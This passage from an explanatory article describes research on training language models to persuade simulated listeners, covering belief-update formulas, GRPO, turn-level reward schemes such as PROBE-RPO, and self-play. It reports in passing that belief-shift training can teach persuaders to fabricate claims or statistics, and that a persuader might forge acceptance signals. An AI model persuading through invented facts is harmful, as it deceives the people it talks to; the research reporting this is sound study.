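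The software ends a conversation only at the third rejection, so Hartley can recover from the first two. If she next presents results from patients like Webb's, the fourth check lets the conversation continue, and Webb says what still bothers him. If he accepts conditionally, she has about two more exchanges to win his full agreement.

In PersuArena, the rules for irritation and trust are instructions in a prompt, and a model has to apply them by rereading the conversation. The software keeps no score for either. It only reads the decision, counts rejections and ends the conversation. Even so, listeners did not just become more agreeable as conversations went on. With every persuader, at least 15% of turns made the listener less open, by the researchers' measure.

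Listeners given the same instructions can respond very differently depending on which model plays them. Liu and colleagues tested one trained persuader on 60 scenarios with three different models playing the listener. Against listeners with identity-threat profiles, it won full acceptance 80% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna played them, 65% with Qwen3-14B and 30% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure rests on few scenarios, but the differences are large. The researchers didn't compare PersuArena's listeners with people, so it is unclear which model is the most realistic.

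### A listener with linked beliefs

In a research framework called PersuasionTrace, Moore and colleagues use a Bayesian network, rather than the language model, to determine how far the simulated listener's opinion moves. The network is a set of statements that may each be true or false, with probabilities that describe how they depend on each other. For example, someone who believes that constant scrolling shortens attention spans is more likely to agree that social media are making people stupid.

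The researchers built networks for 27 propositions, with an average of 3.45 supporting or opposing beliefs each. Gemini 3 Flash generated the beliefs and the links between them, and a second model estimated how likely a random American adult would be to hold each combination. The networks therefore reflect the models' estimates of what people believe, and the researchers did not fit them to survey answers.

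At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into at most five arguments. For each argument, it records which beliefs the argument concerns, whether it helps or hurts the persuader's case, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority. A formula then updates the listener's beliefs. Finally, a language model is given the new beliefs and writes a reply that fits them.

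The following small example applies the formula to the blood-pressure patient. All of its numbers are invented, and it has only two statements:

- **Safe:** "A low dose wouldn't make me dizzy."
- **Take:** "I should take the tablet."

The patient thinks there is a 20% chance that Safe is true. If it is, he is 70% convinced that he should take the tablet. If it isn't, he is 20% convinced. His overall belief in Take is therefore

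0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30.

The doctor explains why side effects are rarer at low doses. The first model scores how strongly this supports the doctor's case as 0.9, where 0.5 would be neutral, and its relevance to Safe as 1. This patient responds to logic, and the argument's force on him is 0.9. The formula turns these scores into a multiplier:

- strength = force ÷ 3 × relevance = 0.9 ÷ 3 × 1 = 0.3
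- direction = 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8
- multiplier = 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24

An equally strong argument against the doctor's case would give a multiplier of 1 ÷ 1.24. The program multiplies the probability of each combination in which Safe is true by 1.24, then divides all four probabilities by their new total, 1.048, so they add up to 1 again.

| Safe | Take | Before | Multiplied | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
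| True | True | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| True | False | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| False | True | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| False | False | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.611 |

The patient's belief in Safe rises from 20% to about 24%. His belief in Take rises from 30% to about 32%, although the doctor said nothing directly about whether to take the tablet. Each argument changes a belief only slightly, but a message can contain several arguments, and one argument can affect several beliefs. The patient might now say that a low dose sounds less worrying but that he still remembers his father.

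The formula also explains why bare assertions do little to persuade this listener. The instructions for scoring logic exclude opinions stated without an explanation. "You should take the tablet" contains no logic, emotion or claim to authority, so its force should be close to zero and its multiplier close to 1.

### How realistic is the network?

Moore and colleagues recorded 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade a person in the United States. Each participant took part once and rated their agreement again after every message. In 84 of these conversations, all about whether social media are making people stupid, 44 participants hardly changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs by an average of 44 points out of 100. Most of that change came early and some of it later reversed, which a before-and-after measurement would miss.

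The researchers tested the network alongside two prompted models. One was the plain version described above. The other was also told which related beliefs mattered, but not how to update them.

| Test | Bayesian network | Plain model | Model told about the beliefs | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Extra movement for bare assertions, compared with GPT-5's arguments | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not tested |
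| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | Not tested |
| Error in matching real people's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |

In the first row, the network scored about as well as real people, but the scores came from another model, GPT-5.4, which read each conversation and the listener's belief ratings. They show that the network's behaviour fits GPT-5.4's representation of people, which may be wrong in the same ways as other models' representations. GPT-5.4 also judged only one conversation at a time. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that this can miss differences that appear only across many conversations, such as when the listeners are each believable but all alike. The sample was also small. The paper reporting the scores gives 50 conversations per group, but lists only 32 for the human group it drew on.

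The second row shows how prompted models overreact to trivial arguments. In one case on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the plain model's belief at about 0.03, but using bare assertions instead raised it from 0.03 to 0.92.

The third row measures whether a listener is easier to move in one direction than the other. In one extreme case, the model that had been told about the related beliefs almost completely disagreed at first that felons should regain the right to vote, and it moved to 0.93 when the persuader argued in favour. But when it started out almost completely agreeing, arguments against didn't move it at all. A persuader trained on such a listener would get high scores for some positions and almost none for others, however well it argued.

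The last row is the most direct comparison with people. The researchers started each listener with the beliefs of a real participant, reran the conversation, and compared the results with those of other participants who started with similar beliefs. They also compared people with each other in the same way. The network had the smallest error, but the gaps were tiny, so its large lead in human-likeness almost disappears when the comparison is with people's actual beliefs. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal, and the test covered only one proposition.

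The ranking of persuaders also changed with the listener. The researchers ran 405 conversations between each listener and each of the six persuaders. The template of bare assertions ranked second with the plain model, first with the model told about the beliefs, and last with the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the network than with either prompted model. Moore and colleagues argue that a listener most persuaded by bare assertions is probably unrealistic, because leading models are known to persuade people.

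That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the network's ranking is right. The network ranks the template last largely because its formula gives little weight to unexplained claims, and the researchers didn't test the template on people. The experiment does show that a persuader's score on one simulated listener isn't a general measure of its skill.

The network also needs a new set of beliefs for each topic, which may be impractical for thousands of training scenarios. It leaves out threats to identity and trust built up in a relationship, which PersuArena's instructions are meant to cover. A simulated listener could in principle combine the two designs, using a formula for its beliefs and a profile for its feelings about being persuaded.

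### Equations for different kinds of listener

Instead of building a network for each topic, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, specify the listener with a general equation for how people respond to evidence. One of these, proposed by the economist David Grether, is easiest to write with odds:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

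The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability. Suppose a juror thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the juror's probability of guilt rises from 50% to 80%. It rises to only 67% if β is 0.5, because the juror underreacts, and to 94% if β is 2, because the juror overreacts. Lowering α below 1 makes the juror give less weight to earlier beliefs. Other equations describe listeners who move only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer, or who give up some accuracy to keep a belief they prefer.

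The researchers put these equations into prompts for models playing the court in trials from the Old Bailey records, which Wei and colleagues also used. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the transcripts into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each pointed to guilt. To check the annotations, 35 crowdworkers reviewed 435 pieces and changed the annotations for 229. Their ratings of strength still correlated moderately with the model's, at 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence.

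Large models could follow the equations from a prompt, but small ones could not do so reliably. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each model more the closer its stated belief came to the equation's answer. The training reduced their error by an average of 26.5% for parameter values outside the training range. Although this shows that the models learned to follow the equations better, it doesn't show that they became more like people.

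The researchers used real verdicts from 446 court sessions containing 56,623 cases. For each session, they estimated the values of α and β and the conviction threshold that best fitted its verdicts. On ten randomly chosen sessions, they compared prompts containing these numbers with persona prompts that described the same tendencies in words.

| Model playing the court | Verdicts matched with persona | Verdicts matched with equation |
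| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.0% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 79.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 57.0% | 54.9% |

Equations improved the match for five models, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points, and made it slightly worse for the two Llama models. The comparison somewhat favours the equations, because their numbers came from verdicts in the same sessions and were more precise than the personas' descriptions. A match on the verdict also doesn't show that the model's belief changed as the court's did while the evidence came in. Still, this is one of the few listener designs that researchers have checked against decisions with real consequences.

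Changing α or β in the equations also creates a new listener, so it is easy to produce a varied group. Cheng and colleagues trained some persuaders against a mixture of such listeners and others against Bayesian listeners only. The persuaders trained on the mixture changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more on average, even when GPT-5 mini played the listener. In the conversations the researchers examined, these persuaders explained how pieces of evidence were connected, answered objections in advance and used weak evidence more carefully.

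## Scoring a conversation and crediting its turns

A simulated patient agrees to take a tablet after ten turns with a doctor model. The model asked about his father, offered a low dose, invented a statistic and repeated itself twice, but the software records only that he agreed. If training rewards every message equally, the model becomes more likely to invent a statistic next time, as well as to ask a good question.

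Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as conversations get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of proposed solutions, estimates that when a task takes 100 turns and ends in plain success or failure, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a one-turn task. Persuasion experiments usually run for three to ten turns, so the problem is milder in them.

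### Comparing runs of the same scenario

Before crediting turns, a developer has to decide whether the whole conversation went well. A belief shift of 0.20 may be excellent with a stubborn patient and poor with an agreeable one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for training on mathematics problems, replaced that network with an average. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt *i*, with reward r_i, gets the score

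A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

This score is the attempt's advantage. For the four runs of the blood-pressure conversation described earlier, the standard deviation is about 0.127, which gives these advantages:

| Run | Belief shift | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −1.18 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.78 |
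| 3 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.78 |
| 4 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +1.18 |

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all scenarios on the same scale. It also means that four runs with nearly equal scores can change the model as much as four with very different scores, because shifts a tenth as large would produce the same advantages.

Every word in a run gets the run's advantage. Training raises the word's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. Once the probability has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20%, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. A penalty also grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

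GRPO thus does not solve the credit assignment problem. *ProCAP* (2026) notes that every turn in an attempt receives the same credit, so training rewards harmful turns in successful attempts and penalizes useful turns in failed ones.

It also learns nothing from a group with identical results, whether the conversations were all excellent or all terrible. If all four patients had moved by 0.20, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation would all be zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Standard software then sets the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains.

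This happens often when a task is very easy or very hard. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of identical results as

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

where p is the chance of success and G is the number of attempts. With four attempts, it is 12.5% for a persuader that succeeds half the time, but 81% for one that succeeds 5% of the time. Beginners can be that bad: one untrained persuader discussed below won full agreement in exactly 5% of its test conversations.

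DAPO drops groups of attempts that all receive the same reward and replaces them with new tasks. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that generating the useless attempts has already used computation by then. A more finely graded reward also helps, as does scoring individual turns, because four conversations that end the same way rarely reach that ending through the same exchanges.

### A reward from the economics of persuasion

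GRPO works with any reward. Cheng and You's *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* takes its reward from Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the earlier example of the car seller who admits to exaggerating. In that theory, the seller commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The buyer knows the rule, updates his beliefs by Bayes' theorem and acts in his own interest.

Suppose 30% of a seller's cars are good, and the buyer will buy only if he is at least 50% sure that a car is good. If the seller reveals nothing, the buyer never buys. If the seller always tells the truth, the buyer buys 30% of the time. The seller's best rule is to call every good car good, along with three in seven of the bad ones. He then calls 60% of the cars good, and half of those are good, which is just enough for the buyer to buy. This doubles the seller's sales compared with always telling the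 truth. But the seller can mislead a rational buyer only so far, because the buyer's average belief that a car is good must still equal the true share of good cars (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%).

The seller's gain from persuasion is the payoff it gets minus the payoff it could have expected if the buyer had acted on his starting belief, or prior. Here that is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 sales per car. Cheng and You used the same difference as the reward:

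reward = sender's payoff from the listener's action − sender's expected payoff under the prior.

In the experiments, the listener's "action" is a position on a claim, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and a higher position gives the sender a higher score. If the prior gives the sender a score of 3 and the listener ends at 5, the gain is 2.

In practice this is close to an ordinary belief shift. The payoff doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The published prompts give the persuader a claim to defend but don't commit it to a rule that the listener knows, so the buyer lacks the protection the theory provides. Under GRPO, even subtracting the prior payoff has no effect, because it is the same for all runs of a scenario and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

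Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights against a frozen Llama listener with 8 billion. They used about 2,700 cases from four collections of human debates and arguments, and tried both PPO and GRPO. The table shows how many points the listener moved on the seven-point scale, on average, after three rounds of conversation.

| Source of the claims | Untrained | PPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
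| Anthropic's persuasion data set | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| ChangeMyView | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Debate.org | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Perspectrum | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The gains are real but small. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, moved the same listener by 1.27 points without special training. When the persuader could send only one message, training raised the average from −0.01 to 0.03.

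The researchers also tested the trained persuaders on two listeners from other developers. With Mistral 7B, the three-round average rose from 1.34 to 1.67 (PPO) or 1.58 (GRPO). With Qwen2.5 7B, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.86 or 0.87. So the persuaders had learned something that carried over to other listeners. Still, the score depended far more on the listener than on the training. The untrained persuader moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained ones moved Llama.

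To check that the Llama listener was a reasonable stand-in for a person, Cheng and You recruited 45 people online to assess 149 transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 was the persuader. They judged the listener to have moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third, and rated how reasonable the size of its movements was at about 5 out of 7. Some complained that the listener asked questions the persuader had just answered. Nobody tried to persuade the recruits themselves, and the transcripts didn't include the trained persuaders.

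### Letting a judge divide the credit

One way to score individual turns is to have a judge model read the finished conversation and decide which lines helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, did this for Sotopia, a set of role-played social situations in which each character has a goal that the other can't see. GPT-4o rated the contribution of every line from 0 to 1, and the line's reward was

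r_t = G × contribution,

where G is the conversation's score out of 10 for reaching the goal. In a conversation that scored 9, a line with a contribution of 0.5 would earn 4.5. In one that scored 2, even the best line could earn no more than 2. GPT-4o also credited lines for building the relationship and for finding things out, and the researchers averaged the three rewards after rescaling them.

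During reinforcement learning, each line from the persuader has to be scored before the conversation ends, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict GPT-4o's ratings from the conversation up to that line. They tested several ways of assigning credit on 14 difficult scenarios, and GPT-4o scored how well the trained model reached its goal.

| Training | Goal score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
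| Every line gets the full score G | 5.61 |
| One chosen line gets all of G | 6.64 |
| Lines get shares of G that add up to 1 | 6.74 |
| GPT-4o rates each line independently | 7.21 |
| The same, with relationship and knowledge added | 7.81 |

Giving every line the full score did worse than using no reinforcement learning. This shows that a reward model learns little from labels that are the same for good and bad lines. It isn't quite a test of GRPO on whole conversations, because here the labels were used to train a reward model.

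Each line had to be rated with hindsight. When GPT-4o rated lines without seeing what came next, the final score was 6.69, slightly below the score for imitation alone. A question about the patient's father, for example, may look like small talk until the answer reveals why the patient distrusts the tablet.

Yu and colleagues argue that their model didn't just learn to get high scores from GPT-4o, since it also improved with other judges and other partners. Human ratings support this only in part. People rated the final version 5.89, the version trained on the goal alone 5.80, and an earlier method 5.41. GPT-4o scored them 7.81, 7.21 and 6.84. The human ratings therefore show some benefit from crediting lines, but almost none from adding relationship and knowledge to the goal, which raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60.

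The model's lead over GPT-4o as a conversationalist is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that it scores 7.17 on the difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as its partner, while GPT-4o scores 6.97. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list the same method at 6.68 in *SAVOIR*.

Feng and colleagues also object to assigning credit in hindsight, because it credits a line with whatever happened to follow it. They instead estimate what would usually follow. Their software removes different combinations of the speaker's lines, has the models play out the rest of each shortened conversation twice, and scores the endings. A line's credit is its Shapley value, the average difference it makes to the score when added to different combinations of the others.

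In an invented conversation with two lines, a question and an offer, the ending scores 2 with neither line, 3 with only the question, 4 with only the offer, and 8 with both. The question adds 1 point if it is added first and 4 if it is added after the offer, so its credit is the average, 2.5. The offer adds 2 points if it is added first and 5 if it is added after the question, so its credit is 3.5. The two credits add up to the full improvement of 6 points, and the question gets credit for making the offer work better. Crediting turns this way raised the score on the difficult scenarios from 6.68 to 7.18, but labelling a single conversation can take up to 400 simulated continuations.

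*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each line as the conversation proceeds. Its judge writes two to four yes/no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and consistency with the character, and counts how many the line meets. Rapport has more weight early in the conversation, and progress has more weight in the middle. Because the judge scores each line without knowing how the conversation ends, this resembles the scoring that failed in Sotopia-RL. However, the reward also includes the final result, which PPO passes back to earlier turns.

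They prefer PPO because the fifth turn may be part of a friendly negotiation in one conversation and an attempt to repair a quarrel in another. A group average treats these turns alike, while PPO's second network can predict a different score for each. In tests with four partner models, their version of Qwen2.5 7B reached 52.3% of its goals, compared with 48.6% for Sotopia-RL's. However, the two versions were trained with different rewards as well as different algorithms, and PPO and GRPO tied in Cheng and You's three-round conversations.

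### Asking the listener instead

A judge has to guess what moved the listener. Liu and colleagues obtain the score from the listener itself, using PersuArena's simulated people with hidden reasons for resisting. Their method, PROBE-RPO, repeats the following steps at every turn:

1. The persuader writes a message, and the listener replies in character.
2. The software copies the conversation and adds a yes/no question for the listener. It does this for three questions: whether the persuader understands what really worries the listener, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before.
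3. The software reads the probabilities that the listener model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. It subtracts the second from the first, so a listener at 85% yes and 10% no scores 0.75.
4. The average of the three scores is the listener's belief after turn t, B_t, which lies between −1 and 1.
5. The software discards the copies, so the questions never enter the real conversation.

The reward for the turn is half the change in belief:

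turn reward = (B_t − B_(t−1)) ÷ 2.

Rewarding the level of belief would pay the persuader for an agreeable listener. Rewarding the change pays it only for movement. In the blood-pressure example, the scores might go like this:

| Point in the conversation | B | Turn reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first message | −0.9 | |
| The doctor asks what worries the patient | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| The doctor offers a low dose | 0.3 | 0.3 |
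| The doctor proposes a check after four weeks | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.8 |

The total depends only on the patient's belief at the start and end: (0.7 − (−0.9)) ÷ 2 = 0.8. The doctor can't raise it by dragging out the conversation or by upsetting the patient and then soothing him, since the fall in belief would subtract as much as the recovery added. *TRACE* (2026) uses the same property to stop AI agents from padding their work. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses a related method that lacks this property. It trains models that ask questions to find an answer, rewarding increases in the model's own belief in the right answer without penalizing decreases. In persuasion, such a rule could reward a doctor for losing the patient's trust and then winning it back.

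With only per-turn rewards, a persuader could score well by making the listener feel steadily better without ever asking for a decision. The method adds a reward at the end of the conversation: 3 points if the listener accepts, 1 if it accepts on a condition, −1 if it remains undecided and −3 if it rejects the proposal. The listener announces its decision with a special marker. The software deletes this marker from the persuader's messages so that the persuader can't forge an acceptance. A judge model also reads the transcript and adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the persuader's strategy.

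Each message's final score is the conversation's GRPO advantage plus the adjusted turn rewards from that message onwards. The developers first multiply the turn rewards by a weight, 0.5 in the main experiment, so the example's rewards become 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. They then subtract the average for all turns in the group. If that average were 0.05, adding up the results from each message onwards would give the three messages an extra 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The opening question gets the most because it is also credited for the later turns it made possible.

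Real listeners' scores rarely climb this smoothly. In 83% of readings, the model was almost certain of its yes-or-no answer, so belief tends to jump. In one test conversation, a laboratory manager has to persuade a senior scientist, who resents pressure, to repeat an experiment before publishing it.

| Persuader's move | Understands my worry | Is persuasive | I am more open | Turn reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
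| Asks what lies behind the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Presents the check as a matter of credibility | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.01 |
| Proposes a simple 30-day procedure | 0.99 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Hands the decision back to the scientist | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Calls it a shared choice, and the scientist accepts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

An end-of-conversation score would have treated all five messages alike. Asking the listener and asking a judge of the same size each take about 0.3 seconds per turn, but asking the listener saves memory because it is already loaded.

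### What the turn rewards added

Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 persuader with 4 billion parameters against a frozen Qwen3 listener with 14 billion, generating four conversations for each scenario. They then tested the persuader with the same listener on 120 new scenarios.

| Persuader | Accepts | Accepts on a condition | Undecided | Rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
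| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best prompted model | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Trained on the decision only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the decision and strategy score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on turn rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| PROBE-RPO, with all three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

When the untrained model failed, it usually left the listener undecided. PROBE-RPO turned many of these conversations into acceptances and cut the average number of turns from 8.1 to 5.7, but it didn't reduce outright rejections. Training with turn rewards alone brought many listeners to a conditional yes but no further.

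The difference between 52.5% and 35.8% is the fairest measure of what turn rewards add, because the two versions were otherwise trained identically. But each version was trained only once, so some of the gap may be luck. The lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 is less informative, because Haiku is small for an Anthropic model and was not trained with this listener.

A moderate weight on the turn rewards worked best. After 60 training steps, full acceptance was 21.7% with a weight of 0, 52.5% with 0.5, and 25.0% with 1. The best saved version of each run reached 35.8%, 52.5% and 30.0%, respectively. The researchers compared the weights on the same 120 scenarios they used for the headline result, so that result may be slightly inflated.

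The problem with a weight of 0 was groups with identical results, which made up 21% of all groups and about 35% late in training. With a weight of 0.5, they made up only 10%, and the turn rewards still let the model learn from most of them.

A weight of 1 made the persuader's training depend too much on the listener's belief, which is nearly as high after a conditional acceptance ("yes, if the price is right") as after a full one. The best persuader trained with this weight left its listeners just as favourable as PROBE-RPO did, with an average final belief of 0.67, but won full acceptance in only 30% of conversations. A developer going by the training scores would have missed this, because they were best with a weight of 1.

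An analysis of 5,108 messages helps explain the conflict. Messages that spelled out who would do what, and when, were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance, the largest increase for any move, yet they earned the lowest turn rewards. Questions about the listener's concerns earned the highest turn rewards but had no clear effect on acceptance. The trained persuader learned to use both moves. It asked about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, then shifted to concrete plans and requests for a decision in the middle of the conversation.

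Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as emergent. But every persuader, trained or not, receives instructions that include the advice "Diagnose first", explain how each outcome is scored, and recommend changing approach when an argument fails. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught a small model to follow good advice it had previously followed badly. That is useful, but less surprising than if the model had discovered the strategy unaided.

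The three questions also don't cover whether the persuader's claims are true, so a listener who believed a false statistic could answer yes to all three. Other persuaders trained on belief shift have learned to fabricate claims. The formula could include a question about whether the listener felt pressured, with a yes counting against the persuader, but the researchers haven't tried one.

### Listeners it had not met

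Liu and colleagues ran a fixed set of 60 test scenarios with two other models as the listener to see whether the persuader had only learned the habits of its training partner. The table gives the rate of full acceptance for each persuader.

| Listener | PROBE-RPO | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
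| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 23.3% | 38.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% | 10.0% |

The trained persuader won more full acceptances than the other persuaders with every listener, and it did better with GPT-5.6 Luna as the listener than with the model it had practised on. With the Haiku listener, it won more full acceptances than Luna did as a persuader, but both reached 76.7% when conditional acceptances were also counted.

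Success with two unfamiliar models is good evidence that the skill isn't tied to one model's quirks. It is weaker evidence of general persuasiveness, because all three listeners had the same instructions for deciding when to accept, reject or walk away. A persuader that had learned to satisfy those instructions would do well with any model that followed them. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested the persuader on people, who follow no such instructions.

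## Training partners and whether the model learns to adapt

The PROBE-RPO persuader trained with one frozen listener but also did well with two others. A developer can instead train a persuader with a copy of itself that learns alongside it, a separate opponent that learns to resist it, or a varied pool of partners.

| Partner | What it teaches | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen partner | What works on that partner | The model memorizes the partner's weaknesses and then stops improving |
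| Learning copy | How to keep up with an equally strong partner | The copies develop habits that only they share |
| Separately trained opponent | How to answer the best objections to its current approach | The opponent becomes unrealistic, or the two go round in circles |
| Varied pool | What works on many partners | The pool may not vary in the ways that people do |

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared training against a fixed opponent with training through self-play, using simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker. A model trained against a frozen Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning 0% of its games against that opponent to winning 62.5% over 384 training steps, but its results on other tests levelled off. A model trained against itself kept improving on those tests. It won only about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself,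 as expected when two players are nearly equal.

Liu and colleagues interpret the model's rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that it was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits. The win rate alone isn't enough to show this, because any improving player wins more often against an opponent that doesn't change. The plateau on the other tests is better evidence that the model was exploiting those habits.

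### Why self-play suits zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let V(a, b) be the first player's average winnings with strategy a against an opponent with strategy b. The first player can work out the worst result of each strategy and choose the one whose worst result is best. The opponent can do the same in reverse. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that both calculations give the same number, provided the game is finite and the players may choose at random:

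max over a of min over b of V(a, b) = min over b of max over a of V(a, b).

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, that number is 0, and each player can secure it by choosing every move a third of the time. A player who favours rock will lose to anyone who notices and plays paper. A copy that is also learning will eventually learn to exploit this, so self-play tends to remove such weaknesses. A player without any weaknesses averages at least 0 against any opponent, including one it did not train with.

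Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) write in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that, in theory, self-play is guaranteed to find an optimal strategy in certain zero-sum games, given a large enough model and enough computation. In rock-paper-scissors, simple training methods can still cycle through the three moves without settling on a strategy. An optimal strategy also protects against losing but may not exploit a weak opponent. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Debate before a judge is also zero-sum if only one debater can win, which is part of the appeal of self-play there.

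### How copies develop private conventions

Players with a shared interest can succeed by agreeing on something arbitrary. Suppose Ann and Ben have three books to divide, and they agree that Ann will get two and Ben one. Each of them then privately writes down a number, and the deal counts only if the numbers add up to three. They can both write their own share (2 and 1) or both write the other's share (1 and 2). But if Ann writes her own share and Ben writes Ann's, the numbers are 2 and 2, and the deal fails. With 10 points for the team whenever the numbers add up, the payoffs are:

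| | Ben writes his own share | Ben writes Ann's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann writes her own share | 10 | 0 |
| Ann writes Ben's share | 0 | 10 |

A model that trains with a copy of itself can settle on either habit and get a perfect score, then score zero with a new partner who has the other habit. This can't happen with optimal strategies in a zero-sum game, because each one guarantees at least the same result against any opponent.

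Most conversations lie between pure competition and pure cooperation. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price but usually both want a deal. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to be healthy, even if they disagree about the treatment. Because such conversations are partly cooperative, a model that practises persuasion with a copy of itself could come to rely on phrases, formats or signals of agreement that no real buyer or patient would recognize.

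### One negotiation game with three objectives

Liao and colleagues tested this with the game of books, hats and balls from Facebook's 2017 experiment. They kept the game nearly the same and changed the reward. If one player's items are worth X to that player and the other's are worth Y to the other, the first player's reward is

R = X + λY.

With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 it is the original game, and with λ = −1 it is strictly competitive. In each round, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations with above-average rewards. They repeated this process up to ten times. They also collected 1,175 games between the models and paid volunteers.

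| Objective | Average score with its own copy | Average score with people | Games with people that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative (maximum 19) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 33% → 64% |
| Original (maximum 10) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13% → 77% |

The gains with people are large, and the models kept writing normal English, unlike Facebook's bots. But the models mostly learned to follow the rules. Untrained GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 7% of games, and it often made up items or got their values wrong. Training cut the share of false or inconsistent messages from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one.

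In the original version, the deals didn't improve. Among games with people that ended in a deal, the correlation between rounds of training and the model's score was almost zero (−0.04). After ten rounds, 49% of all games with people ended in a division in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Those games made up about two thirds of the ones that ended in a deal, much the same share as before training. In the cooperative version, only 38% of all games with people ended in such a division.

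Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, which should have suited it best. The model learned to write down the *other* player's share, as in the second row and second column of the table about Ann and Ben. This worked against a copy of itself but not against GPT-4, and in early trials with people about 95% of games ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of successful games, which left the model learning from a few odd ones.

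Their filter may also have contributed. Few games gave either player a positive score, so they also kept zero-scoring games that ended in a valid agreement. This rewarded the copies for agreeing by any means, which turned a competitive game partly into a coordination game. The number of agreements is also a poor measure of skill, because a rational player in this version would refuse any deal that favoured the other side.

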